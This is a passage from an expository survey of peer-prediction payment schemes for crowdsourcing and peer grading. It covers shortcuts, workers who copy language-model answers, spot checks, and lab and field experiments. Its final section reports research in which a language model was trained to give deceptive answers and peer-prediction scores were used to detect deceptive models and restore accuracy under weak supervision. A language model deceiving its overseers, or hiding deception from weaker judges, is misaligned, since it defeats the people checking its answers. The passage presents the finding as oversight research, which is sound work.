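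The theorem does not show that the shortcut always pays more. Honest reporting may still pay best if workers disagree about brightness or nearly all the images are dark. But a requester who doesn't know what else her workers notice cannot tell whether the shortcut pays more.

### Paying for what the shortcut leaves out

Shortcuts can also discourage people who know the answer from reporting it. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, ask which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert who is paid for agreeing with others can therefore expect to earn more by saying Florida.

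Their solution relies on the expert knowing that most people will say Florida. More generally, they assume that a worker who has worked carefully also knows what a hasty worker would report. The requester can then ask for both answers and pay for what the careful answer adds to the hasty one.

In their main example, ten graders judge an essay. A grader can note only its length, check the writing as well, or do both and also read for quality, with each step taking more effort. Good essays are well written 80% of the time. Graders always get the length right, the writing right 90% of the time and the quality right 70% of the time. The table shows how much a grader's reports reveal about a peer's signals, measured by mutual information.

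| Grader reports | Peer's length signal | Peer's writing signal, given length | Peer's quality signal, given length and writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| Length and writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
| All three | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |

If the requester paid for the total, reading for quality would raise a grader's pay by only about 1%. She therefore sets a separate price for each column: almost nothing for length, about 0.56 for writing and about 424 for quality. A grader can then expect to earn 5 by reading for quality, or 1.86 by stopping at the writing. Two of the ten graders can read for quality at a cost of 5, which the expected payment just covers. The other eight would need 10, so they do better to stay out.

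Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, with suitable prices, each worker does best by choosing the level of effort that suits her costs and reporting everything she learned, provided the others do the same. The result requires that at least two workers find the most careful work worth doing. The requester must also know which signals take less effort to obtain, or have enough tasks to learn this from the reports.

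The high price for quality creates a new risk if the list omits a shortcut. Suppose the graders can see the author's name, which is unrelated to the length and the writing, and two of them agree to call an essay good if the name begins with A to M. If half of the names do, their "quality" reports share 0.693 nats of information beyond the listed shortcuts. At a price of 424, each of the two graders would earn about 294 instead of 5.

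### Workers who ask the same language model

A chatbot gives workers a shortcut for almost any task. If Mira and Tom paste the same question into the same language model, they will often get the same answer, whatever either of them thinks. Two measurements from 2026 differ widely on how common this is.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged respondents who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted something into every open question, or admitted using a model. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific, which recruits people for research, and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They could not confirm that any particular answer came from a model. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related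 internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

The flagged answers resembled each other more than the other answers did. The survey asked people whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 flagged respondents, 16 named a scientist, and six of those named Alan Turing. Only one of the other respondents named a scientist. A rule that pays for surprising agreement would reward two strangers who both named Turing.

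Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed model use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. All of the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer in 1% of the submissions, and this share did not rise over time. Although 68% of the workers had made at least one such submission, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the total.

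The true share may be higher, because about three quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the study did not collect. Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions. They paid for all 60 that had a payment decision and were for tasks whose instructions clearly forbade AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, and software for detecting machine-written text does not work on these.

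The two studies cover different platforms, and one reports the share of people in a single survey while the other reports the share of submissions over three years. For peer payment, the important figure is how often both workers in a pair use a model. If 1% of answers come from a model and the requester pairs workers at random, this happens in about one in 10,000 pairs. At the Mechanical Turk rate, it happens in 70% of pairs, and a worker who answers without a model will usually be paired with someone who used one.

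A worker may gain by copying a language model even if no other worker does. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, studied a dataset in which people compared two answers written by language models. GPT-4's choices had more in common with a human labeller's than two experts' choices had with each other. Under a rule that pays for mutual information, Mira would then earn more by copying GPT-4 than by judging for herself, even if Tom were honest.

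### Allowing for the model's answers

Zhang and colleagues propose that the requester ask a model the same questions herself and then adapt Correlated Agreement, which pays for matches that are more common than chance.

1. She groups the tasks by the model's answer.
2. She picks a bonus task that Mira and Tom both did, and a penalty task of Tom's from the same group.
3. She scores how well Mira's answer to the bonus task fits Tom's answer to it, and subtracts how well it fits his answer to the penalty task.

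If the requester knew about the brightness shortcut, she could remove it with the same idea, by comparing dark images only with dark images. Workers who report brightness say "yes" to all of these, so they match on both the bonus and the penalty and earn 0. Honest workers still earn 0.195, because brightness is unrelated to violence.

Language models are harder to allow for, because the requester does not see the answers that the workers copied, and her own run of the model may give different ones. The method protects against every kind of cheating only if her answers account for nearly all the correlation between the copied answers, and between the copied answers and the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition with five models on the comparison dataset and on 3,459 social media comments that people had rated as hateful, offensive or toxic, and found that it did not hold. Some correlation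 remained even when the requester and the cheaters used the same model.

A weaker condition generally held when both workers used the same model. After allowing for the requester's answers, two people's labels were more closely related to each other than a copied label was to a person's label or to another copied label. This is enough to make honesty pay best when the alternative is to judge some tasks and copy or guess the rest. It does not cover a worker who looks at each image and then combines her own answer with the model's, for instance by saying "yes" if either answer is "yes".

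Zhang and colleagues also replaced some of the labellers in their data with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They calculated how often a real labeller would score higher than a cheater. On the comparison dataset, this was 85% on average with their method, against 70% with ordinary Correlated Agreement. On the toxicity ratings, it was 91% against 89%. When no cheaters used a model, older statistical methods often did better.

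These tests cannot show how workers would respond to being paid this way. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and a requester would have to find out which models her workers use now. The method also pays only for what a worker's judgement adds to the model's answer, so careful work that adds nothing earns no more than copying.

### The checking rate

A requester who lists the possible shortcuts may miss one. If she can find out some of the correct answers, she can pay for accuracy on those questions and a flat amount for the rest. She can either mix known-answer questions into the job so that workers cannot recognize them, or ask a trusted person to label a random sample afterwards.

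Suppose she checks each question with probability q and pays a bonus b if the checked answer is right. A careful worker is right with probability A and bears a cost c for each question. A worker who does not look is right with probability a. The careful worker expects qbA − c, and the other expects qba. Looking is therefore worthwhile if

q × b × (A − a) ≥ c.

Suppose the bonus is 1 dollar and careful work costs the worker 4 cents and raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9. Then q, the fraction of questions the requester checks, must be at least 0.04/0.4 = 0.1. If the requester checks more than one question in ten, careful and honest work is strictly dominant, because this condition does not depend on the other workers' reports.

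The earlier result that only flat pay is strategy-proof for crowdsourced answers still holds, because it concerned pay that depends only on reports. Here, Mira's pay also depends on the correct answer, which no colleague can alter. She does not know that answer, but her signal changes what she believes it to be.

The requester must check more questions when workers have better shortcuts. If Mira can copy answers from a model that is right 80% of the time, looking carefully improves her accuracy by only 0.1, and the requester must check 40% of the questions to make it worth her effort. If the model is right more than 86% of the time, a bonus of 1 dollar is too small even if the requester checks every question.

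Only the product of q and b matters, so the requester could check 1% of the questions and pay 10 dollars for each correct answer. This requires fewer checks but makes a worker's earnings depend more on luck. The mix of checked questions also matters. If 95% of the images are harmless, a worker who always says "no" is right more often than a careful worker with 90% accuracy. The requester can avoid this by using equal numbers of violent and harmless images as known-answer questions.

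### Adding peer payment to the checks

Gao and colleagues show that a requester who wants to check as few answers as possible does better to pay a flat amount for unchecked answers than to compare them with a peer's, even though the flat payment may seem wasteful.

In the brightness example, suppose looking carefully costs Mira 0.02 per image. The requester checks a fraction q of the images and pays for those by the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, with a trusted evaluator in Tom's place. Pay for the other images is flat. If the evaluator's judgements are related to Mira's as Tom's are, she earns 0.195 on a checked image by being honest and 0 by reporting brightness. Honesty is then worthwhile if 0.195q ≥ 0.02, which requires checking about 10% of the images.

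If the requester uses peer payment for the unchecked images, each worker earns 0.195 − 0.02 = 0.175 per image when everyone is honest. If everyone reports brightness, each earns 0.5 on the unchecked images, or 0.5(1 − q) on average. Honesty therefore pays more only if q is above 65%. The requester could instead check often enough that a single worker would gain by not reporting brightness when everyone else does, but this requires checking about 75% of the images.

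With checks alone, a worker's incentives don't depend on what the other workers do, whereas peer payment gives her a reason to do whatever they are doing. Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, checks alone never need a higher checking rate than checks combined with any of the detail-free peer rules they knew of. One condition is that the shortcut leads to each possible answer equally often.

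Their comparison holds peer payment to a demanding standard: honesty must be the best equilibrium for everyone. A requester who trusts her workers to settle on the honest equilibrium needs no checks in this example, because honesty is already an equilibrium when looking costs less than 0.195. The comparison also counts only checks and treats payments as free, which suits a teacher who rewards students with marks better than a company that pays in dollars.

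### Double or Nothing

Known answers also let the requester discourage guessing. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) allows workers to skip questions. The requester chooses a threshold T and wants workers to answer a question if they think their chance of being right is above T, and to skip it otherwise. She hides some questions with known answers among the others and pays workers according to their results on the hidden ones.

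With a threshold T of 1/2, three known-answer questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents. Each correct answer doubles it, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero. For other thresholds, a correct answer multiplies the reward by 1/T.

If a worker believes her answer is right with probability p, answering multiplies her expected reward by p/T, and skipping leaves it unchanged. She therefore does best to answer exactly when p is above T, and to choose the answer she thinks most likely. Her pay does not depend on other workers, so this strategy is strictly dominant. The proof assumes that she maximizes her expected pay and that her beliefs about different questions are independent.

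Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only rule that gives workers these incentives and satisfies a weak condition they call "no free lunch", which requires that a worker get the minimum payment if she gets every known-answer question she attempts wrong. For a minimum payment of zero and a threshold of 1/2, the proof has three steps.

1. A worker who is exactly 50% sure must be indifferent between answering and skipping. So, whatever happened on the other questions, the payment for a skip is the average of the payments for a correct and a wrong answer.
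2. No free lunch says that one wrong answer and two skips pay zero. Replace one of those skips with an answer. By the first step, the payments for a correct and a wrong answer average zero, and since neither can be negative, both are zero. Doing the same with the other skip shows that a single wrong answer always leads to zero.
3. The payment for a skip is therefore half the payment for a correct answer, so each correct answer doubles the reward. The maximum of 80 cents means that the reward must start at 10.

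A more familiar rule pays a third of the 80 cents for each correct answer and half as much for each skip. It gives workers the same incentives to answer or skip, but those who skip everything or guess at random between two options earn 40 cents on average, compared with 10 cents under Double or Nothing. Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule with the right incentives pays random guessers so little.

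The requester cannot reduce the payment for skipping every question to zero, because a worker who was unsure of every answer would then have nothing to lose by guessing.

The drawback is that careful workers can also lose their whole payment. A worker who is right 90% of the time and answers all three known-answer questions earns 58 cents on average, but she gets nothing 27% of the time.

Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, with 35 workers per task for each payment method. Workers paid under the rule made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers who earned a fixed amount per correct answer, at a similar or lower total cost. After majority voting, the error rate was usually lower too, often by half or more. But workers on the fixed rate could not skip questions, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the payment rule from the effect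 of being able to skip.

### Correcting for an imperfect answer key

Known answers may be wrong. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) shows how to correct the payments if the requester knows how often the answers are wrong.

Suppose a teaching assistant labels the images and is wrong 20% of the time, whatever the true answer is. The requester wants to pay 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but she can see only whether the worker agrees with the assistant. She can pay 4/3 for agreement and charge 1/3 for disagreement. A correct answer then earns 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1 on average, and a wrong answer earns 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.

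The worker therefore has the same incentives as with a perfect key, but luck affects her pay more. If the assistant is wrong 40% of the time, the payments become 3 and −2. If it is wrong half the time, no correction is possible, because its labels contain no information.

Liu and colleagues apply this correction to proper scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts, and extend it to requesters who have no answer key. The requester instead scores each worker against a randomly chosen peer's report, and estimates that report's error rates from many workers' reports on many similar tasks. Honest forecasting is then a dominant strategy if each worker treats all her tasks alike.

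Besides the forecasts, the requester needs to know only whether the events happen more or less than half of the time. For example, she might know that most studies in a journal replicate, without knowing how many. This lets her distinguish honest forecasts from forecasts that have all been reversed, which a detail-free rule cannot do. On 14 sets of real forecasts, the resulting scores were closer to forecasters' true accuracy than those from other peer prediction methods.

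The version without an answer key does not solve the problem of shared shortcuts, because it assumes that workers' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Liu and colleagues say that truthful elicitation without correct answers is impossible unless this assumption holds. If Mira and Tom copy the same model, they make the same mistakes, and the requester counts their agreement as accuracy. For the same reason, a language model is a poor answer key for workers who may be copying from it.

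### Checking what people claim about themselves

Checks can also be scarce when people report their own ability. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) considers a home exam in which students report their scores, from 0 to 1, and want the highest possible grade. The teacher can retest some of them in class. The teacher wants every honest student to get at least their true score, whatever the other students do.

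Their mechanism uses a cutoff. Suppose it is 0.5 and grades cannot be negative. A student who reports 0.5 or less gets 0.5 without a retest. A student who reports a higher score x faces a retest with probability (x − 0.5)/x. She gets x unless a retest contradicts her report, in which case she gets 0.

A student who falsely reports 0.8 therefore faces a retest with probability 0.375 and expects 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Every other false report also earns 0.5 on average, so students above the cutoff do strictly better by reporting honestly. Students below it expect 0.5 whatever they report, so for them honesty is only very weakly dominant. The teacher can break most of these ties by retesting slightly more often.

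Meir and colleagues prove that, for any other mechanism that meets the same requirements, some cutoff does at least as well on both the number of retests and the amount by which grades exceed true scores. If scores were distributed as they are on the SAT, an American college admissions test, the teacher could keep the average excess below 5% of the grade by retesting 20% of the students. She can retest less if she can give negative grades. With a lowest grade of −1, the student who reports 0.8 has only a one-in-six chance of being retested.

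Real retests are noisy, and a teacher who punished every mismatch would punish honest students who had a bad day. For this case, Meir and colleagues use a proper scoring rule. In the simplest version, a student who reports x faces a retest with probability x. Without a retest, her grade is x + 1/4. With one, it is twice the new score minus 3/4. If her true average is t, her expected grade is

1/4 + t² − (x − t)²,

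which is greatest when x = t. Honesty is now strictly dominant, even for students with low scores, but the teacher has to retest more students and give some grades that are too high. A student whose true average is 0.1 expects a grade of 0.26.

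## How the mechanisms work with real pay and real workers

The guarantees for peer payment concern a worker's average payment and assume she wants to maximize it. This is reasonable if the requester pays the same amount for every point. But requesters often pay a fixed bonus to workers whose scores pass a cutoff, and a student who earns marks for grading essays may care only about getting an A. In both cases the goal is to reach a cutoff, and lying can raise the chance of doing so even when it lowers the average score.

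### When a bonus rewards lying

Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings first proposed the peer truth serum for opinion polls. The requester pays Mira 1/R(x) if she and Tom both answer x, where R(x) is the share of all answers that are x, so she earns more for matching on a rarer answer. Honesty is an equilibrium if Tom is more likely to say x when Mira sees x than when she sees anything else. This condition is weaker than the one output agreement needs, because x doesn't have to be Tom's most likely answer.

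Suppose again that violent images are so common that each worker sees "yes" 88% of the time. A match on "yes" earns 1.14 and a match on "no" earns 8.33. If Mira saw no violence, she expects 2.78 from saying "no" and 0.76 from saying "yes". If she saw violence, she expects 1.03 from saying "yes" and 0.76 from saying "no". Honest workers average 1.24 per image, while a worker who always says "no" averages 1.

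Suppose Mira labels ten images and gets a bonus only if her average score is at least 2, which requires matching Tom on "no" several times. She matches him on "no" for 4% of the images if she is honest and 12% if she always says "no". As a result, she has a 6% chance of getting the bonus if she is honest and an 11% chance if she always says "no". With a cutoff of 1, her chance would be 66% if she is honest and 34% if she always says "no", so the cutoff determines which behaviour is more likely to earn the bonus.

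Correlated Agreement, which pays for agreement beyond chance, has a similar problem with bad scores. Suppose Mira and Tom label two images and the requester uses each image once as the bonus and once as the penalty. In the running example, Mira averages 0.195 if she answers honestly, but 4.5% of the time she gets −1, the lowest possible score. If she always says "yes", she always gets 0. A worker who would lose her account for a score of −1 might prefer to always say "yes".

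### Honesty at every cutoff

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, propose a stronger guarantee. Write S(F) for Mira's score when she uses strategy F and Tom is honest, and let T be honesty. A rule is stochastically dominant-truthful if

Pr(S(T) ≥ t) ≥ Pr(S(F) ≥ t)

for every score t and every strategy F. Wherever the requester puts the cutoff, honesty then gives Mira at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy. This is equivalent to saying that honesty is best on average for every worker who prefers higher scores to lower ones, whether she cares about cents, letter grades or avoiding a bad result. The guarantee still assumes that Tom is honest, so it is a stronger kind of equilibrium and does not make honesty a dominant strategy.

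Output agreement meets this condition if each worker's own signal is also her peer's most likely signal. She earns either 1 or 0 on a single question, so her average payment equals her chance of earning 1. Zhang and colleagues found that the peer truth serum and Correlated Agreement do not meet the condition in general.

The simplest fix is a lottery. The requester rescales Mira's score so that the lowest possible score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then uses the result as her probability of winning a fixed prize. Under the peer truth serum with the probabilities above, a match on "no" always wins, a match on "yes" wins with probability 0.14, and a mismatch never wins. For one image, Mira wins 14.9% of the time if she is honest and 12% if she always gives the same answer. With only one prize, every worker wants a higher chance of winning it. Miller and colleagues had already suggested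 lotteries for workers who dislike risk.

### The price of a lottery

The drawback of a lottery is that it adds luck to an already noisy score. Zhang and colleagues measure this effect with sensitivity, defined as the rate at which a worker's average score rises with her effort, divided by the standard deviation of her score. Effort is the share of images she looks at, and she guesses on the rest.

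Suppose Mira labels 100 images under output agreement in the running example. If she looks at all of them, she matches Tom on 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If she looks at only 80, her average falls by 3.9 points, or 0.85 standard deviations. If the requester replaced the score with a single lottery, skipping those 20 images would lower her chance of winning from 70% to about 66%. That drop is less than a tenth of the lottery's standard deviation, so a careful worker and a lazy one would be almost impossible to tell apart.

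Partition rounding recovers part of the lost sensitivity. The requester divides the questions into groups, scores each group, runs a lottery for each score and averages the results. With K groups, this is √K times as sensitive as one lottery based on a single group. The peer truth serum needs only one question per group, so 100 images give 100 lotteries. Correlated Agreement needs two questions per group, and effort affects the score only through the bonus question, so it uses the images less efficiently.

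### Enforced agreement

Zhang and colleagues also designed a payment rule, called enforced agreement, for tasks with two possible answers. It doesn't need a lottery. The requester fixes in advance how many times each answer will appear. If Mira gives one answer too often, the requester picks some of those reports at random and changes them to the other answer. The requester then pays Mira for each match with Tom.

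Suppose Mira labels ten images, of which nine look violent to her and one does not, and the requester wants nine "yes" answers and one "no". If Mira is honest, the requester changes nothing and she expects 8.5 matches. If she says "yes" to everything, the requester changes one answer at random, usually for an image that looked violent to her, and she expects 8.1. Under plain output agreement, she would expect 8.5 matches from honesty and 8.8 from always saying "yes".

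Because the totals are fixed, a lie can only move answers to the wrong images. For every violent image that Mira labels "no", some harmless image gets a "yes". She then matches Tom on the pair with probabilities 0.67 and 0.09, instead of 0.91 and 0.33. Both probabilities are lower when she lies, so honesty gives her a better chance of reaching every possible score. The proof works for any totals the requester chooses, provided that one worker seeing an answer makes the peer more likely to see it too.

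When a question has three or more possible answers, a worker who relabels her answers can get a distribution of scores that honest reporting does not dominate. Honest reporting then gives her only the highest average score, and only if the requester knows how the signals are related or can estimate it well.

The sensitivities for 100 images in the running example, when the worker looks at all of them, are as follows.

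| Rule | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Output agreement | 4.3 |
| Enforced agreement, with 55 "yes" and 45 "no" | 3.8 |
| Peer truth serum, partition rounding | 3.7 |
| Correlated Agreement, partition rounding | 1.4 |

Output agreement ranks first, but it makes honesty best only when neither answer is too common. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with probabilities estimated from two sets of real labels. For yes-or-no judgments of whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis, enforced agreement was the most sensitive of the rules that did not need output agreement's condition. The peer truth serum was more sensitive only when each answer's share was within about 3 percentage points of 50%. Even a requester who knew nothing about the mix of answers and enforced equal totals usually did better than with the peer truth serum. For tweets sorted into four kinds of sentiment,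 the peer truth serum with partition rounding was the most sensitive rule with the full guarantee.

They then simulated 50 workers who each labeled 50 items and chose the effort that maximized their pay minus cost. Bonuses for scores in roughly the top quarter, combined with enforced agreement, achieved a given level of effort for less money than any truthful rule that paid in proportion to the score. The saving grew as the requester asked for more effort. These simulated workers responded perfectly to small differences in expected pay, which real workers may not notice.

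### Payments as a measure of quality

Sensitivity also matters for fairness. A student who graded carefully will not be satisfied with a good expected grade if her actual grade is poor. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) defines a rule's measurement integrity as its ability to reward better reports with higher payments. A rule with high measurement integrity might rank a class of graders in nearly the right order. According to Zhang and colleagues, later work showed that sensitivity and measurement integrity correspond one to one.

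Burrell and Schoenebeck tested payment rules on a simulated class and on real grades. In the simulation, each student graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10, and students differed in effort and in how harsh they were. The real grades came from an algorithms course at Northwestern University, with 49 to 94 students in each of four semesters and about 10,900 peer grades in total. They measured how well the payments separated good graders from bad ones when everyone was honest, and how much a student could gain by misreporting.

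Most rules from the research literature measured quality worse than simple baselines, such as paying graders by how close they came to the average grade. The rules that measured quality best were also easy to game. In the simulations, a rule's theoretical guarantee only roughly predicted how well it resisted misreporting.

With eleven possible grades, the determinant mechanism needs at least 22 submissions that two students have both graded. Students who grade four submissions per assignment would all get a score of 0, so Burrell and Schoenebeck had to change the setting to test the mechanism. Even then, it did not measure quality particularly well.

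Adding a statistical model of how students grade improved the results. The model estimates each submission's true score and each grader's harshness and reliability, and the requester uses these estimates to calculate the payments. Some payment rules then did better on both tests and had the best balance between measuring quality and resisting manipulation. This approach is less general, since a teacher has to find a model that fits her students.

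The conditions behind the guarantees may not hold in classrooms either. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated payment rules on three million peer assessments from the online course platform edX. Burrell and Schoenebeck report that this analysis cast doubt on the peer truth serum's condition, especially when the scale has many grades.

### The candy game

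Simulations assume people will understand the incentives and respond to them. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested this assumption with 1,988 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who played 861 games. In the game, children visit one of two houses on Halloween, chosen at random, and each secretly receives a candy. One house gives M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%; otherwise they give gummy bears. Each child then tells a clown which candy she got, and the clown pays her according to what all the children claim.

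Players could not communicate, but after each round they saw a summary of what the others had claimed. Most games lasted 20 rounds. Players earned a dollar for taking part and a bonus equal to their average reward in the game. The instructions allowed any claim. The researchers designed four peer payment rules, each of which made honesty an equilibrium, and compared them with flat pay.

| Payment rule | Reward per round if all are honest | What players did |
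|---|---|---|
| $1.50 for matching on M&M's, $1.20 for matching on gummy bears | $0.91 | Everyone claimed M&M's in 8% of games at first and about 46% by the end |
| $1.50 for any match | $0.98 | Everyone claimed gummy bears in 36% of games by the end |
| Four players, no equilibrium in which all make the same claim | $0.90 | No game settled on honesty, and more than half of players claimed almost at random |
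| Four players, only $0.15 each if all make the same claim | $0.50 | No game settled on honesty, and 26% of players always claimed M&M's by the end |
| Flat $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest in every round |

Under the rule with a larger reward for M&M's, players averaged $1.13 per round, compared with the $0.91 they would have earned by being honest. About 15% of them were honest throughout. When all matches paid the same, players switched to claiming gummy bears, the more common candy, and some said afterwards that they had done this on purpose. The two four-player rules prevented players from settling on one claim, as intended, but did not make them honest.

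Gao and colleagues conclude that peer payment may do harm when honest reporting takes no more effort than lying. Flat pay is strategy-proof, and in this game it worked better than every alternative. But players received their candy before making any decisions, so those under flat pay had no work to skip. They also played alone, so part of flat pay's advantage may come from their not seeing what others claimed.

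### Counting cameras

In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014), Faltings, Pu and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers the tedious task of counting the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34. Some workers first read that similar images had 60 on average. The researchers ran 14 versions of the task, each in two batches of 50, and compared the average answer with the correct count.

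Every version was meant to pay about 5 cents. Under the simplest peer payment, a worker received 1 cent, plus 4 cents if another worker's count was within one of hers. A simplified peer truth serum paid 1 cent for a match close to the current average and 6 cents for any other match.

| Bonus | Error after no hint | Error after the false hint of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 5.63 |
| Matching a peer | 0.35 | 3.34 |
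| Peer truth serum | not tested | 0.80 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 7.23 | 11.74 |

The peer truth serum removed most of the error that the hint had caused, a statistically significant improvement over no bonus (p = 0.009). Its advantage over a plain matching bonus was less certain (p = 0.06). Some of the gain may be due to which workers chose the task, since the no-bonus version advertised 5 cents and the others advertised 1 cent. When the researchers ran the no-bonus version at 1 cent, its error after the false hint fell to 2.84. Compared with that version, the peer truth serum reduced the error by about 70% instead of 85%.

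The Bayesian Truth Serum, which also asks workers to predict other people's answers, did worse than paying no bonus. The share of workers who found the task difficult rose from 9% to 28.5%. But Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey by Leslie John and others in which more psychologists admitted to questionable research practices when the survey used the Bayesian Truth Serum than when it did not. Psychologists may find it easier to predict their colleagues' answers than workers who count phones for a few cents do.

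### Why the two experiments disagree

Workers in the counting task did not settle on an uninformative answer, though the hint gave them an obvious one. The two experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why.

| | Candy game | Counting task |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 2 | Any number |
| Rounds with the same people | 20 or 30 | 1 |
| Feedback on others' answers | After every round | None |
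| Effort needed to be honest | None | Several minutes of counting |

Faltings and colleagues point to the repetition and the lack of effort in the candy game. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, suggest that coordinating is harder when there are many possible answers. These experiments did not vary these features one at a time. Work in which people answer yes-or-no questions all day and see their bonuses is closer to the candy game, while hiring a stranger for a single count is closer to the camera task.

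### Removing the serum's weak point

Under the original peer truth serum, workers have an obvious way to collude. If they all report the rarest answer, they all get the largest payment on every question. For example, if 88% of images are violent, two workers who always say "no" would each earn 8.33 per image.

Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, fix this by calculating R(x) from the other workers' answers to the whole batch of tasks. A match on x earns 1/R(x) − 1 and a mismatch costs 1, with all payments multiplied by a constant the requester chooses. If everyone always says "no", then R("no") is 1 and each worker earns 0. A worker who guesses also earns 0 on average, whatever she guesses. Unlike Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, this one does not require any worker to do more than one task, although it works best with a large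 batch.

Researchers tested the new peer truth serum on students in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university. The students earned bonus points for grading parts of one another's quizzes with the correct solutions in front of them. Three groups took turns under three schemes: a constant bonus, a bonus for matching a peer, and the peer truth serum. On the first two quizzes, when each student graded four partial solutions, the schemes made no significant difference. On the third quiz, each student graded ten.

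| Scheme on the third quiz | Students | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| Peer truth serum | 16 | 6.9% |
| Matching a peer | 16 | 10.5% |
| Constant bonus | 14 | 12.0% |

The difference from the constant bonus was barely significant (p = 0.0497). With one positive result in three quizzes and about 15 students per group, a group of slightly better graders could explain the difference. The more reliable finding is that no scheme led to a disaster, even though the students knew each other. Burrell and Schoenebeck add that the test cannot show whether students worked harder or lied less.

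Radanovic and colleagues also calculated what 116 air pollution sensors in Strasbourg would earn for reporting one of four pollution levels every hour for four weeks. Sensors that reported truthfully earned 6.8 on average. The average fell to 2.3 if all the sensors merged the two lower levels and the two higher ones, and to 0 if they all reported "low". But payments to equally truthful sensors differed widely by location. Those that stayed in one place had average payments from about 0 to 60, and the range narrowed to between 4 and 13 when the simulated sensors moved around at random.

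In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) ran a public platform for online polls and compared peer payment with prediction markets, where people bet on events and later learn the outcome. The two performed similarly, and peer payment could also handle questions whose answers can never be verified.

### Workers who learn

A model of learning helps explain the drift in the candy game. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes imagine a very large population in which strategies that earn more than average gradually spread. Under output agreement in the running example, if a share h of the workers are honest and the rest always say "yes", an honest worker earns 0.70h + 0.55(1 − h) on average and a worker who always says "yes" earns 0.55h + (1 − h). Honesty earns more only if h is above 75%, so even a population that starts out 70% honest ends up always saying "yes". Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, honest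 workers earn 0.195h and the others earn 0, so honesty spreads from any starting point.

The researchers ran this model on the same 104 online course questions as the earlier study of whether grades are categorical. For each question and payment rule, they drew 100 random starting mixes of strategies and counted how often everyone became honest. The strategies included always giving one grade, grading one step too high or too low, and merging neighbouring grades. Under rules that use only one question, such as output agreement and the scoring method of Miller and colleagues, the mix often moved away from honesty. Correlated Agreement was among the most stable rules.

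A logarithmic version of the peer truth serum was equally stable with unlimited peers per task, but much less stable with three, a typical number for peer grading. Even with 16 peers, workers could end up always giving the same answer if enough of them started out doing so. Identical claims are not an equilibrium under the four-player rule, but this did not help much, because populations settled on mixtures in which nearly all claims were identical.

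The model somewhat favours honesty. It leaves out consistent relabelling, and it breaks ties between honesty and other informed strategies in favour of honesty, which matters for Correlated Agreement because such ties can occur under that rule. It also leaves out luck, even though luck makes it hard for real workers to learn which strategy pays.

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) applies the same reasoning to workers who have a detailed impression but can give only a coarse answer, such as "good" or "bad". In the model, workers answer "good" when their impression is above a personal threshold, and they slowly move the threshold towards whatever pays best. An equilibrium is useful in practice only if workers return to it after a small disturbance, because otherwise a slight error in their starting threshold will lead them away from it.

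### Language models as participants

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction on language models, which can answer thousands of questions without fatigue. They adapted the source mechanism from Differential Peer Prediction. A small model acted as the expert, and a participant's score was how much its answer improved the expert's forecast of another participant's answer. They tested this on about 37,000 questions from 85 fields and used the correct answers only to check the results.

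In the training experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters first learned to give deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones then recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Asking a model to judge the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

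They also tested whether the scores could distinguish models instructed to be honest from models instructed to deceive. A judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

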